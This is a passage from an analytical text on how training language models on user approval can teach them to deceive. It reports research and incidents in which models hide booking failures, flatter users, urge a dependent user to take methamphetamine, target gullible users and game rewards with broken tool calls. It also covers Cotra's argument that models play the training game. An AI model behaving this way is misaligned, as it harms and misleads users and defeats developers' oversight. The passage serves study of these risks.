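Users of a finished product give feedback too, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model might learn from such feedback. It used simulated users because an experiment on real ones would have been costly and possibly unethical. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. In most of the settings they chose, the model almost always behaved safely.

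In each round the model held many conversations, and another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers updated the model on both sets with KTO, which needs only approval or disapproval of single answers, and started the next round with the updated model. The model wrote only one reply to each message, so selection took place among conversations with different users rather than among several drafts for the same user.

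In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event, and the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and over the rounds of training it stopped admitting it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the user should go at all, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book.

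Three other settings produced similar changes. When users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as gambling with money they needed, the model learned to encourage them. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. When they asked political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues saw the same kind of change in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. In an early version of the experiment, the model was trained only to imitate the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

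The researchers acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, so the assistant could never please a user by doing its job. In the setting with undecided users, those who took the harmful step always had a good experience afterwards and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly. Language models also played all the users and judged most of the harm. The experiment shows that a safety-trained model can learn these behaviours from ordinary-looking feedback, but it gives little evidence of how often feedback from real users would produce them.

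### Learning whom to mislead

The least realistic assumption is that every user rewards harmful replies, so Williams and colleagues dropped it in the therapy-like setting. They divided the users into a gameable group, who approved when the model encouraged them to do harmful things, and a larger group who preferred sensible advice. Each conversation came with notes about the user, like those an assistant with a memory might keep. The notes described gameable users as easily convinced or too dependent on the chatbot.

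Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. In one comparison, a model trained with 10% gameable users responded to two versions of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling at work. The model urged him to take methamphetamine when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but helped him find other ways of managing stress when the notes described him as open to them.

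Tailoring removes the protection that careful users give to the others, as with the careful and trusting towns. Without the notes, a harmful reply that only 2% of users approved of would disappear within a few rounds.

Words like "dependent" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other clues, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, which came up in passing through details such as a nurse's red stethoscope cover. The model learned which colour marked the users it could exploit, and did so faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility. In another version the opening messages were identical for both groups, and the model had to work out during the conversation which group the user belonged to. It still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also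 in 20% of conversations with the others, because it often guessed wrong.

Paid raters are harder to target in this way because a model normally has no information about who will rate its answer. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. Ashford's councillors are more like users, because their requests name the town and the software may add notes about them.

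### Filters that led to subtler steering

To keep harmful conversations out of the training data, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a list of principles to apply and one that graded harm on a five-point scale and removed anything above a low threshold. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

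In the booking setting, the filter changed how the model misled people. It caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, and the model stopped making them. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which also got good ratings. The filter mostly let this through, even though the researchers had shown it the hidden error messages and told it that concealing errors from the user was a form of deception. Someone who has been talked out of a trip may never learn that the assistant had failed to book it, whereas someone with a fake booking finds out when they try to travel.

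The filter failed for a different reason in the therapy setting. It could detect harm there and removed a large share of the conversations, but training on the milder ones that passed still taught the model to behave harmfully. An update that favours mildly harmful replies probably also favours similar but more extreme ones.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did not help much, even when they made up three quarters of it, though it did make the model look safer on standard tests. The researchers used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test of whether a model writes toxic text. Training on gameable feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests contained none of the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

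The behaviour could still spread to new situations. A model that had learned only to give harmful advice to undecided users also lied consistently about bookings when the researchers tested it on them. So the harmless scores on the standard tests did not mean that the behaviour was confined to its original setting. Williams and colleagues conclude that, to detect it, a developer would have to inspect outputs on the same kind of requests used in training. People outside the company don't have those requests, so they couldn't do this.

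### Competing for a simulated audience

Of these experiments, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the closest to a propose-and-select system, because choosers picked between two drafts and the proposer was then fine-tuned on the winners. The drafts were sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches for political candidates, or social media posts about news stories. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source material, such as the product description.

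GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters who chose between the two drafts without seeing the source material. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the draft that most of the characters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that draft. A second method also trained the model to predict what each character had said about the drafts. They applied both methods to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the new drafts for several kinds of bad behaviour. The figures below are percentages of drafts in which it found them.

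| What the checker looked for | Qwen: before | Qwen: winners | Qwen: winners and comments | Llama: before | Llama: winners | Llama: winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Numbers missing from the source, in speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
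| Numbers missing from the source, in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful acts, in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of these rates rose, but few rose by much. In the first row, Qwen's rise from 0.91% to 1.43% is an increase from about 9 misleading pitches to 15 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. El and Zou ran the checker three times on each set of drafts, which shows how consistent the checker is but not whether a second training run would give the same result.

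The abstract pairs gains and harms from different training runs, which makes the trade-off look tidier than it is in the data. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 6.3% is from Llama trained on winners alone and the 14.0% is from Llama trained on comments as well. For the elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in invented numbers and populist language. The gains are also percentage points above an even split of the audience's choices, while the rises in bad behaviour are relative to small starting rates. The largest rise, 188.6% more "disinformation" on social media, is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79%.

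That label is narrower than it sounds, because the checker looked only for numbers that weren't in the source. For example, it flagged a post about a bombing that gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. It would miss a false statement that contained no number, and it would flag a correct number that came from the model's general knowledge.

In two cases, misleading people and winning approval did not increase together. After training on the winners, Qwen's sales pitches beat the original model's only 0.08 percentage points more often than an even split, so the extra misrepresentation, if real, brought essentially no extra wins. Llama's posts won 2 to 3 percentage points more often after training, but the share with invented numbers fell from 7.78% to 6.64%, or to 5.53% when training also used audience comments, so invented numbers don't explain the gain.

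El and Zou repeated all their experiments with a different audience, whose members were described by age, sex, education level, income and type of home area, with no life story. Populist language and misrepresentation again rose on average. Invented numbers in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly. The shift towards populist language looks like the most reliable result, since it appeared for both models, both methods and both audiences.

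Real people also chose between pitches from the original Llama and from the version trained on winners and comments. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. But the choices covered only 49 products and came from only 38 people, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be. They also can't show that people fell for misleading claims, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading. The model must have become more appealing mostly in other ways.

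### What training added to choosing

El and Zou did not measure the effect of selection alone. They could have done so by letting the audience choose between two drafts from the untrained model and counting how often the winners were misleading. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the change came from the audience's taste and how much from the training.

Choosing the better of two drafts from the original model might have won more often than one round of training. If an audience ranks drafts consistently, the better of two beats a third draft from the same model two thirds of the time. After training, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's 58.8% of the time with the second audience, the largest gain El and Zou report. Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues was similarly weak in the British political experiment, where it did not significantly increase persuasion.

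Under the n-fold limit, exact imitation of the better of two drafts can at most double how often any kind of draft appears. Qwen's invented numbers in posts became 2.4 times as common after training on winners, and 2.9 times as common when training also used comments. The counts are small (about 17 posts before, and 41 and 49 after), so chance might explain the excess over a doubling. Fine-tuning might instead have made invented numbers more common than they were in the training examples, for instance by teaching the model that specific figures please people, whether or not it has any. An experiment with several rounds and a selection-only comparison could distinguish these explanations.

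### The conditions for learned persuasion

These experiments differ in many ways, and none varied one condition at a time with people as judges. Comparing them still suggests when training on approval is likely to produce learned persuasion.

| Experiment | Could an honest answer win approval? | What the approver couldn't check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, stories cut short | Rarely, because the model seldom had the answer | The story | People accepted more wrong answers |
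| Questions, full stories | Yes | Very little | Accuracy rose; nobody tested people |
| Programs | Only if it passed the two easiest tests | Everything the easy tests missed | People accepted more wrong programs |
| Booking assistant | Hardly ever, because the tool always failed | The error message | The model hid its failures |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | Yes, with the other 98% | Harm that comes later | Harmful replies to the 2% |
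| Pitches, speeches and posts | Often | The source material | Small rises in most cases, one clear fall |

The first condition is that an honest answer earns less approval than a misleading one, and the size of the gap seems to matter. In the booking experiment, the assistant could be honest only by reporting a failure, which users disliked every time, and its behavior changed within a few rounds. In the repaired version of the question-answering experiment, the model could raise its score a great deal by being right, and accuracy rose by more than 20 points. Llama's posts are an intermediate case, since Llama could make them more popular without inventing anything. For Ashford, this suggests looking at the plans that councillors turn down. If a plan that admits uncertainty never wins, however good it is, the model can learn from the votes not to admit uncertainty.

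The signal must also be gameable, which usually means the approver lacks some evidence. The reward models had not been given the stories, the users could not see the error, and the evaluators could run only a few tests in ten minutes. Supplying the evidence helped in the repaired experiment but not in the booking experiment, where the filter could see the hidden messages and still passed most attempts to talk users out of booking. Even with the evidence, a checker must recognise that an answer is misleading, which is harder when the answer contains no false statement.

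Training can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes. Wen and colleagues' model already invented evidence before RLHF, and RLHF made it better at doing so. The safety-trained model in the simulated-user experiment hardly ever misbehaved at the start, and each training round sampled 160 conversations per environment. A reply that occurs once in a thousand conversations has about a 15% chance of appearing in such a round, and one that occurs once in a hundred has an 80% chance. The first rounds may have contained no outright lies to reward, but they probably contained slightly evasive replies. Once training had made evasion common, more deceptive replies were no longer rare. Williams and colleagues suspect that KTO is good at picking up such small differences between replies, which would explain how quickly the harmful ones appeared.

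Finally, the model may need to identify the chooser, but only when most choosers would reject the misleading answer. None of the booking users could see the error, so the assistant could mislead them all without telling them apart. The therapy model had to find the 2% of users who would approve, and it could use any feature that correlated with their approval, even a favourite colour. Deleting every mention of gullibility from the users' profiles would still have left cues such as the red stethoscope cover.

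## Do products in use train their models on what users choose?

The booking assistant that hid its failures learned from simulated users, but some companies train their models on what real users do. OpenAI and the company behind the code editor Cursor have both described how they do it. Public leaderboards are a third case, because votes there can influence which version of a model a developer releases and can also become training data. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

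### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to bring back the previous version, which took about a day.

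In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post published that week, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, gives a fuller account. OpenAI updates the model by fine-tuning it on good answers and then using reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and the company decides how much each signal counts. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

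Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point less than a frank one on the main signal and three points more on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, flattery changes the total by 3*w* − (1 − *w*), which is positive once *w* exceeds a quarter. Flattery still lowers the total when the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so a test of that change would find nothing wrong. A second increase, to 0.3, makes training reward flattery. OpenAI did not give the real weights in either post, so outsiders can't tell how close earlier versions were to rewarding flattery.

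The two posts differ on whether the ratings were new. In the first, OpenAI described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of its normal practice. In the second, it said this update added the ratings. Both could be true if earlier versions used the ratings less directly.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on maths, coding, conversation and safety, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and did not mention sycophancy. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

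The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's preferences between two answers, and how much they used the product. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on the same kind of rating, so any flattery the model had learned from the ratings would count as an improvement in the test. The test was also used to choose between two versions of the model, and users' reactions favoured the more flattering one. The expert testers were the only check that used a different standard, so their unease deserved more weight than a few vague remarks would normally get.

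OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good, add tests for sycophancy, give manual testing more influence, and let volunteers try some versions early. It also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. It did not promise in either post to stop training on ratings.

Long-term satisfaction is probably harder to game than a rating given seconds after a reply, because people who act on bad advice may come to regret it. But people can stay satisfied with a misleading answer if they never find out it misled them, like the simulated users whom the assistant talked out of their trips.

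### Suggestions that programmers accept or ignore

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Its model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model on what programmers accept and reject, as Jain and two colleagues (2025) explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Cursor's developers first considered a filter like the one used by GitHub Copilot, a rival product. Copilot had used a small separate model to score each suggestion from 11 pieces of information, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. This filter selected which suggestions to show without training the model that proposed them. Cursor's developers wanted their proposer to stop producing weak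 suggestions, so they used reinforcement learning instead.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, then showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, which presumably discourages the model from offering only trivial completions.

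The method works only with reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor repeatedly releases a model, collects programmers' reactions and updates it. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. Jain and colleagues noted that most other companies train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgments and release a new model every few months.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Most of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want.

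Jain and colleagues reported no gaming, and Tab gives the model less opportunity for it than a flood plan would. The programmer usually sees a short piece of code that they were about to write anyway, and the model isn't penalized for suggesting nothing. But pressing Tab shows only that the code looked right at that moment. A plausible line with a hidden bug earns the same reward as a correct one, and the published results don't include how often accepted code was wrong.

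### An agent trained several times a day

Cursor also has an agent called Composer, which can read files, run commands and edit a program at the user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training it on live use. Cursor's software converts users' reactions into rewards, and each training cycle uses billions of tokens of interaction. The company tests every new version before releasing it, as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

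Composer also learned two ways to game its rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and avoid a bad score. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues wrote that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke the calls deliberately, but the behaviour doesn't require a plan. When training makes a failed attempt less probable, everything else the model might have written at that point becomes more probable, including a broken call. If broken calls never count against the model, their share can keep growing without anything in the model representing the reason. Jackson and colleagues did not publish a test that would distinguish a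 habit from an aim.

The second trick was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants its agent to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward kept favouring questions without limit. The share of requests that led to an edit would have collapsed, but the developers noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

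Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming the reward a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

That condition is hard to meet. Monitoring revealed the clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues mention no complaints about them. Users are most likely to complain about tricks that annoy them. Both of Composer's tricks avoided a bad score, and neither depended on pleasing the user. A trick that did please users would lead to fewer bug reports as it spread.

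Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5 on synthetic programming tasks, where automatic tests supply the reward. Reward hacking can therefore arise without live feedback, though live feedback introduces people's mistakes as well as the software's.

The speed of these cycles also matters. When councillors preferred overstated plans 60% of the time, those plans took 38 rounds of training to become the majority. That would take about eight days at Composer's pace and about three at Tab's. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, and at that rate 38 would take more than seven years. However, a single update can involve many steps of training on one collection of ratings. Real updates also change a model much less than exact imitation would, and Jackson and colleagues say that live feedback is noisy and needs large batches. Still, a company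 that releases several versions a day can't have people read many answers from each one.

Cursor's developers are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. An organisation with its own version could lose the protection that a shared model gets from careful users elsewhere.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

The operators of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turn users' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. Companies advertise their models' rankings, and some have used the site to test several versions of a model before release.

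Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) recorded contests on the site between January and March 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They counted 10 anonymous versions from Google and 27 from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 from Meta including the image leaderboard. Companies could withdraw versions without publishing their scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and they began the study after Cohere's model seemed to appear in fewer contests than commercial rivals.

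Their statistical objection is the winner's curse again, because the highest of many scores is probably due partly to luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped. They did, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can publish the higher of two scores that differ only by chance. The size of the effect is a better reason for doubt. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing many versions and reported inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Arena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would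 produce a gain of about 11 points.

The identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. On the standard Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of contests and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%, so the dispute is over whether private testing gives a slight edge or a large one. Arena also notes that the effect of luck shrinks as the released version receives new votes.

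New votes can't remove a real difference in how much voters like two versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong by the company's internal measures. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to luck. Arena's argument that helping companies find their best models is good holds only if voters prefer better answers, and more votes can't correct a preference for longer or more flattering ones.

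### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which was not the version people could download (Willison, 2025). The arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

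The operators also published more than 2,000 of its contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after the operators added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta answered that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that the company had labelled the model as experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview reported by The Decoder that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

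Meta did not explain whether the experimental version's style came from training on votes, choosing among the 27 private versions, or deliberate design. The difference in ranking shows that a developer can greatly change how much voters like a model, but it does not show which version was more accurate. Emoticons and headings are not misleading in themselves, but they would matter more if voters took them as signs of care and stopped checking the content.

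### From votes to training data

Arena votes can also reach training directly. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes an earlier policy under which companies testing unreleased models received those models' ratings and samples of up to 20% of the votes. Companies that serve their own models also see every request the arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%.

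To test how much such data help, they fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different shares of arena examples. As the share rose from none to 70%, the win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, with no human votes. This limits what can be inferred from the result about the live leaderboard. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning what the judge favours and how much from practising the kinds of question arena users ask.

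Arena has since changed its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, a score earned before release remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers early access on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, which deals with the Llama 4 problem. Companies may still test several versions anonymously, receive the results in private, and discard the versions that voters liked less without publishing their scores. Willison had criticised Arena's first response to the study for ignoring this kind of cherry-picking. Arena also shares conversations with the companies to help improve their models.

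### How far to trust the companies' accounts

OpenAI and Cursor had little reason to invent faults in their own products, so their reports are good evidence that feedback from real users reaches training and can make a model worse. The reports are much weaker evidence about what caused the faults. OpenAI changed several things in one update, and separating their effects would require training versions that each left out one change and comparing how much they flattered users. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish such a comparison.

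Cursor's A/B tests compared new versions with old ones, which shows whether users reacted better to the new model. They did not compare the trained model with an unchanged model that had a better filter on its suggestions. So, like El and Zou's experiment, they can't show how much training adds beyond selection alone.

The accounts also cover only what the companies noticed. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious within days, and Composer's habit of asking questions changed a figure that its developers were already tracking. A small increase in confident wrong answers would be much harder to notice. If such answers convinced ChatGPT's users as they convinced Wen and colleagues' evaluators, OpenAI would see better ratings. None of the accounts describes a model that learned to state falsehoods because users rewarded them, either because that didn't happen or because the companies' measures of approval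 couldn't detect it.

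## Does a trained proposer aim at being chosen, or has it picked up habits that win?

Composer's broken tool calls could reflect either a habit or an aim at a better score. The same uncertainty applies to the therapy model that urged a man described as dependent in the notes to take methamphetamine. Training may have linked certain words in the notes to certain replies, or the model may have predicted that this man would approve and replied accordingly.

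The difference shows when the chooser changes. Suppose Brookhaven's council appoints an engineer who dislikes unsupported claims. If the model only has a habit, it keeps calling barriers proven and its plans start to lose. If it aims at approval and the request mentions the engineer, it writes fair plans for Brookhaven but keeps overstating for towns without one. The approval-seeking model would look more honest, but only where somebody could catch it. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the main near-term danger of models that aim at being selected is that they try to perform well only in ways people can check.

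### What a reward does to a model

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued against the common belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. His argument, which he later limited to methods such as PPO, starts from the fact that the training program uses reward to make the preceding actions more or less likely in similar situations.

In Turner's example, an AI collects rubbish while a person presses a reward button each time some goes into the bin. As the AI works, its network is processing the rubbish, the bin and its own movements, so the updates strengthen the steps that lead from seeing rubbish to picking it up. None of those steps involves the button, so if the AI later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to press it. A council's vote would likewise strengthen the steps that produced the wording of the winning plan.

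Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with reward, so it needn't produce a system that aims at reward. If an AI earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. Turner answered the objection that training keeps whatever scores highest, and so should produce systems that aim at high scores, by pointing out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't organise their lives around doing so.

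Turner expected trained systems to pursue something that had correlated with reward in the past, and the councillors' approval correlates with reward more closely than flood safety does. His argument gives reason to doubt that training produces a model that cares about the reward number itself, but much less reason to doubt that it produces one that tries to please the people whose votes determine that number.

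The argument is also weaker for language models than for an AI that starts out knowing nothing. Turner asked why a beginner wouldn't act on thoughts about reward, and replied that one could equally ask why it wouldn't act on thoughts about the colour of the walls. But a language model has read sales manuals, tender documents and descriptions of AI training before it receives any votes. Some of the processing behind its first flood plan may already concern what councils like to hear, and an update would strengthen that processing along with the rest. Turner acknowledged that he had not yet analysed the effects of pre-training.

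### Why an aim might win

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argued for the opposite conclusion about very capable models. She imagined a company that uses human feedback to train one model on many difficult tasks. To do them well, the model has to understand the world well, including its own training and the people who score it. She compared it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

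Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one. In Cotra's example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would earn more reward by hiding the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model that works out what its evaluators will reward, and supplies it, can do as well as an honest model when the evaluators are right and better when they are wrong. Cotra called this "playing the training game".

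Better evaluators reduce the game-playing model's advantage over the honest one but don't reverse it. Suppose evaluators misjudge one topic in twenty. The game-playing model gains on that topic and ties on the other nineteen. If evaluators misjudge only one topic in two hundred, the gain is a tenth as large. If they never make a mistake, the two models tie, so even then the scores don't favor honesty.

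A small advantage may have little effect, though. In the flood-plan formula, a rare kind of plan that wins 51% of its contests would need about 350 rounds to become the majority, compared with 38 rounds for one that wins 60%. Some people suggested to Cotra that honesty might be simple enough for training to settle on it and stay there, even if game-playing earned slightly more. She thought it unwise to rely on training being strong enough to produce such a capable model but too weak to find a better-scoring strategy.

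Variety among choosers may matter more than the size of the advantage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that a model relying on separate habits does badly in situations where it hasn't formed one. If one town likes proven barriers, another likes low costs and a third likes wetlands, such a model has to learn each taste separately. A model that infers a town's taste from the request can win on its first attempt in a fourth town, so training strengthens that method each time the model meets a new kind of chooser. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, since a model pursuing it doesn't have to reason about how winning would serve some other purpose.

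The same argument suggests that habits would be enough when developers use only a few kinds of score, since a model can then do nearly as well with one habit or narrow motive for each. Current models are also far from perfectly adapted to their rewards, and many probably finish training without ever trying tricks that would have scored well. Predicting people's choices would help a model little if its council always votes the same way, but it would help an assistant with notes on millions of different users much more.

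A system could also seek approval as a means to something else. *The behavioral selection model* uses the word "schemer" for a system that seeks influence after training because it has a further goal. Its example is Claude 3 Opus, a released Anthropic model that rarely schemed, but did so for animal welfare in some contexts and for harmlessness in others. A model can also have an aim in only one kind of task. Anthropic researchers trained one that pursued reward hacking in programming but behaved well in conversation.

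Turner's account of the update and Cotra's account of the best-scoring strategy can both be true. Updates strengthen whatever produced the winning plan. If estimating how the councillors would react helped to produce it, updates strengthen that estimate and the model's reliance on it. The two accounts therefore differ most on what a model computes when the votes start to arrive, and on how much later training changes this.

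*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of reflection and deliberation, so an AI that reasons at length about its own motives might end up with different ones.

### Incentives in the objective

A reporter who says a model "had an incentive" to oversell a barrier may be talking about the training objective rather than anything inside the model. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out when an objective gives a system reason to influence something. They use a causal influence diagram, with one node for the system's decision, one for its reward and the rest for relevant facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For a trained proposer, arrows run from the plan to the councillors' beliefs, from their beliefs to the vote, and from the vote to the reward.

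Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. The chain makes the incentive possible, and without one it cannot exist. Whether it does exist depends on the numbers. Suppose an overstated plan is the best-scoring one and wins 60% of votes. Now imagine that the councillors read the same plan but held the beliefs they would have formed from a fair one. If the plan would then win only 30%, the reward depends on beliefs that the plan creates, and the objective gives the model reason to influence them. The formal definition compares these two averages for every best policy:

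E[*U* with *X* as it would be after decision *d*] ≠ E[*U*],

where *U* is the reward, *X* the councillors' beliefs and *d* some other plan.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward when users click. Posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect users' opinions, which affect later clicks. The system might therefore show posts that stir strong emotions, because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system then earns no extra reward for changing someone's opinion, but it still earns reward for choosing posts that suit them. The separate model has to represent the user before any influence, which a developer might arrange by training it on posts offered one at a time.

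The redesign would be harder to apply to flood plans. A recommender can do its job without changing anyone's politics, but a council asks for plans so it can learn something, and even a fair plan changes its beliefs. The diagram has the same chain of arrows whether the plan informs or misleads the council. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

An incentive of this kind requires something that searches for better-scoring behaviour. Under selection alone, votes don't affect training updates, so Ashford's model has no training objective for the diagram to describe. A developer who keeps whichever version wins the most votes creates such an objective.

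Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate incentives from intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training or lowers its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. A system may never act on an incentive because of limited data, too little training or a poor solution that training never leaves. Incentives can also come from the training data, because a model that learns to predict text written by people lowers its loss by imitating their manipulative passages too. Carroll and colleagues therefore look at the whole training set-up and not only the objective. A system with random weights could in principle manipulate by chance, without any incentive, but they consider this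 extremely unlikely. They emphasise that their use of "intent" makes no claim about minds and doesn't reduce the designers' responsibility.

### Exploiting an opening without an aim

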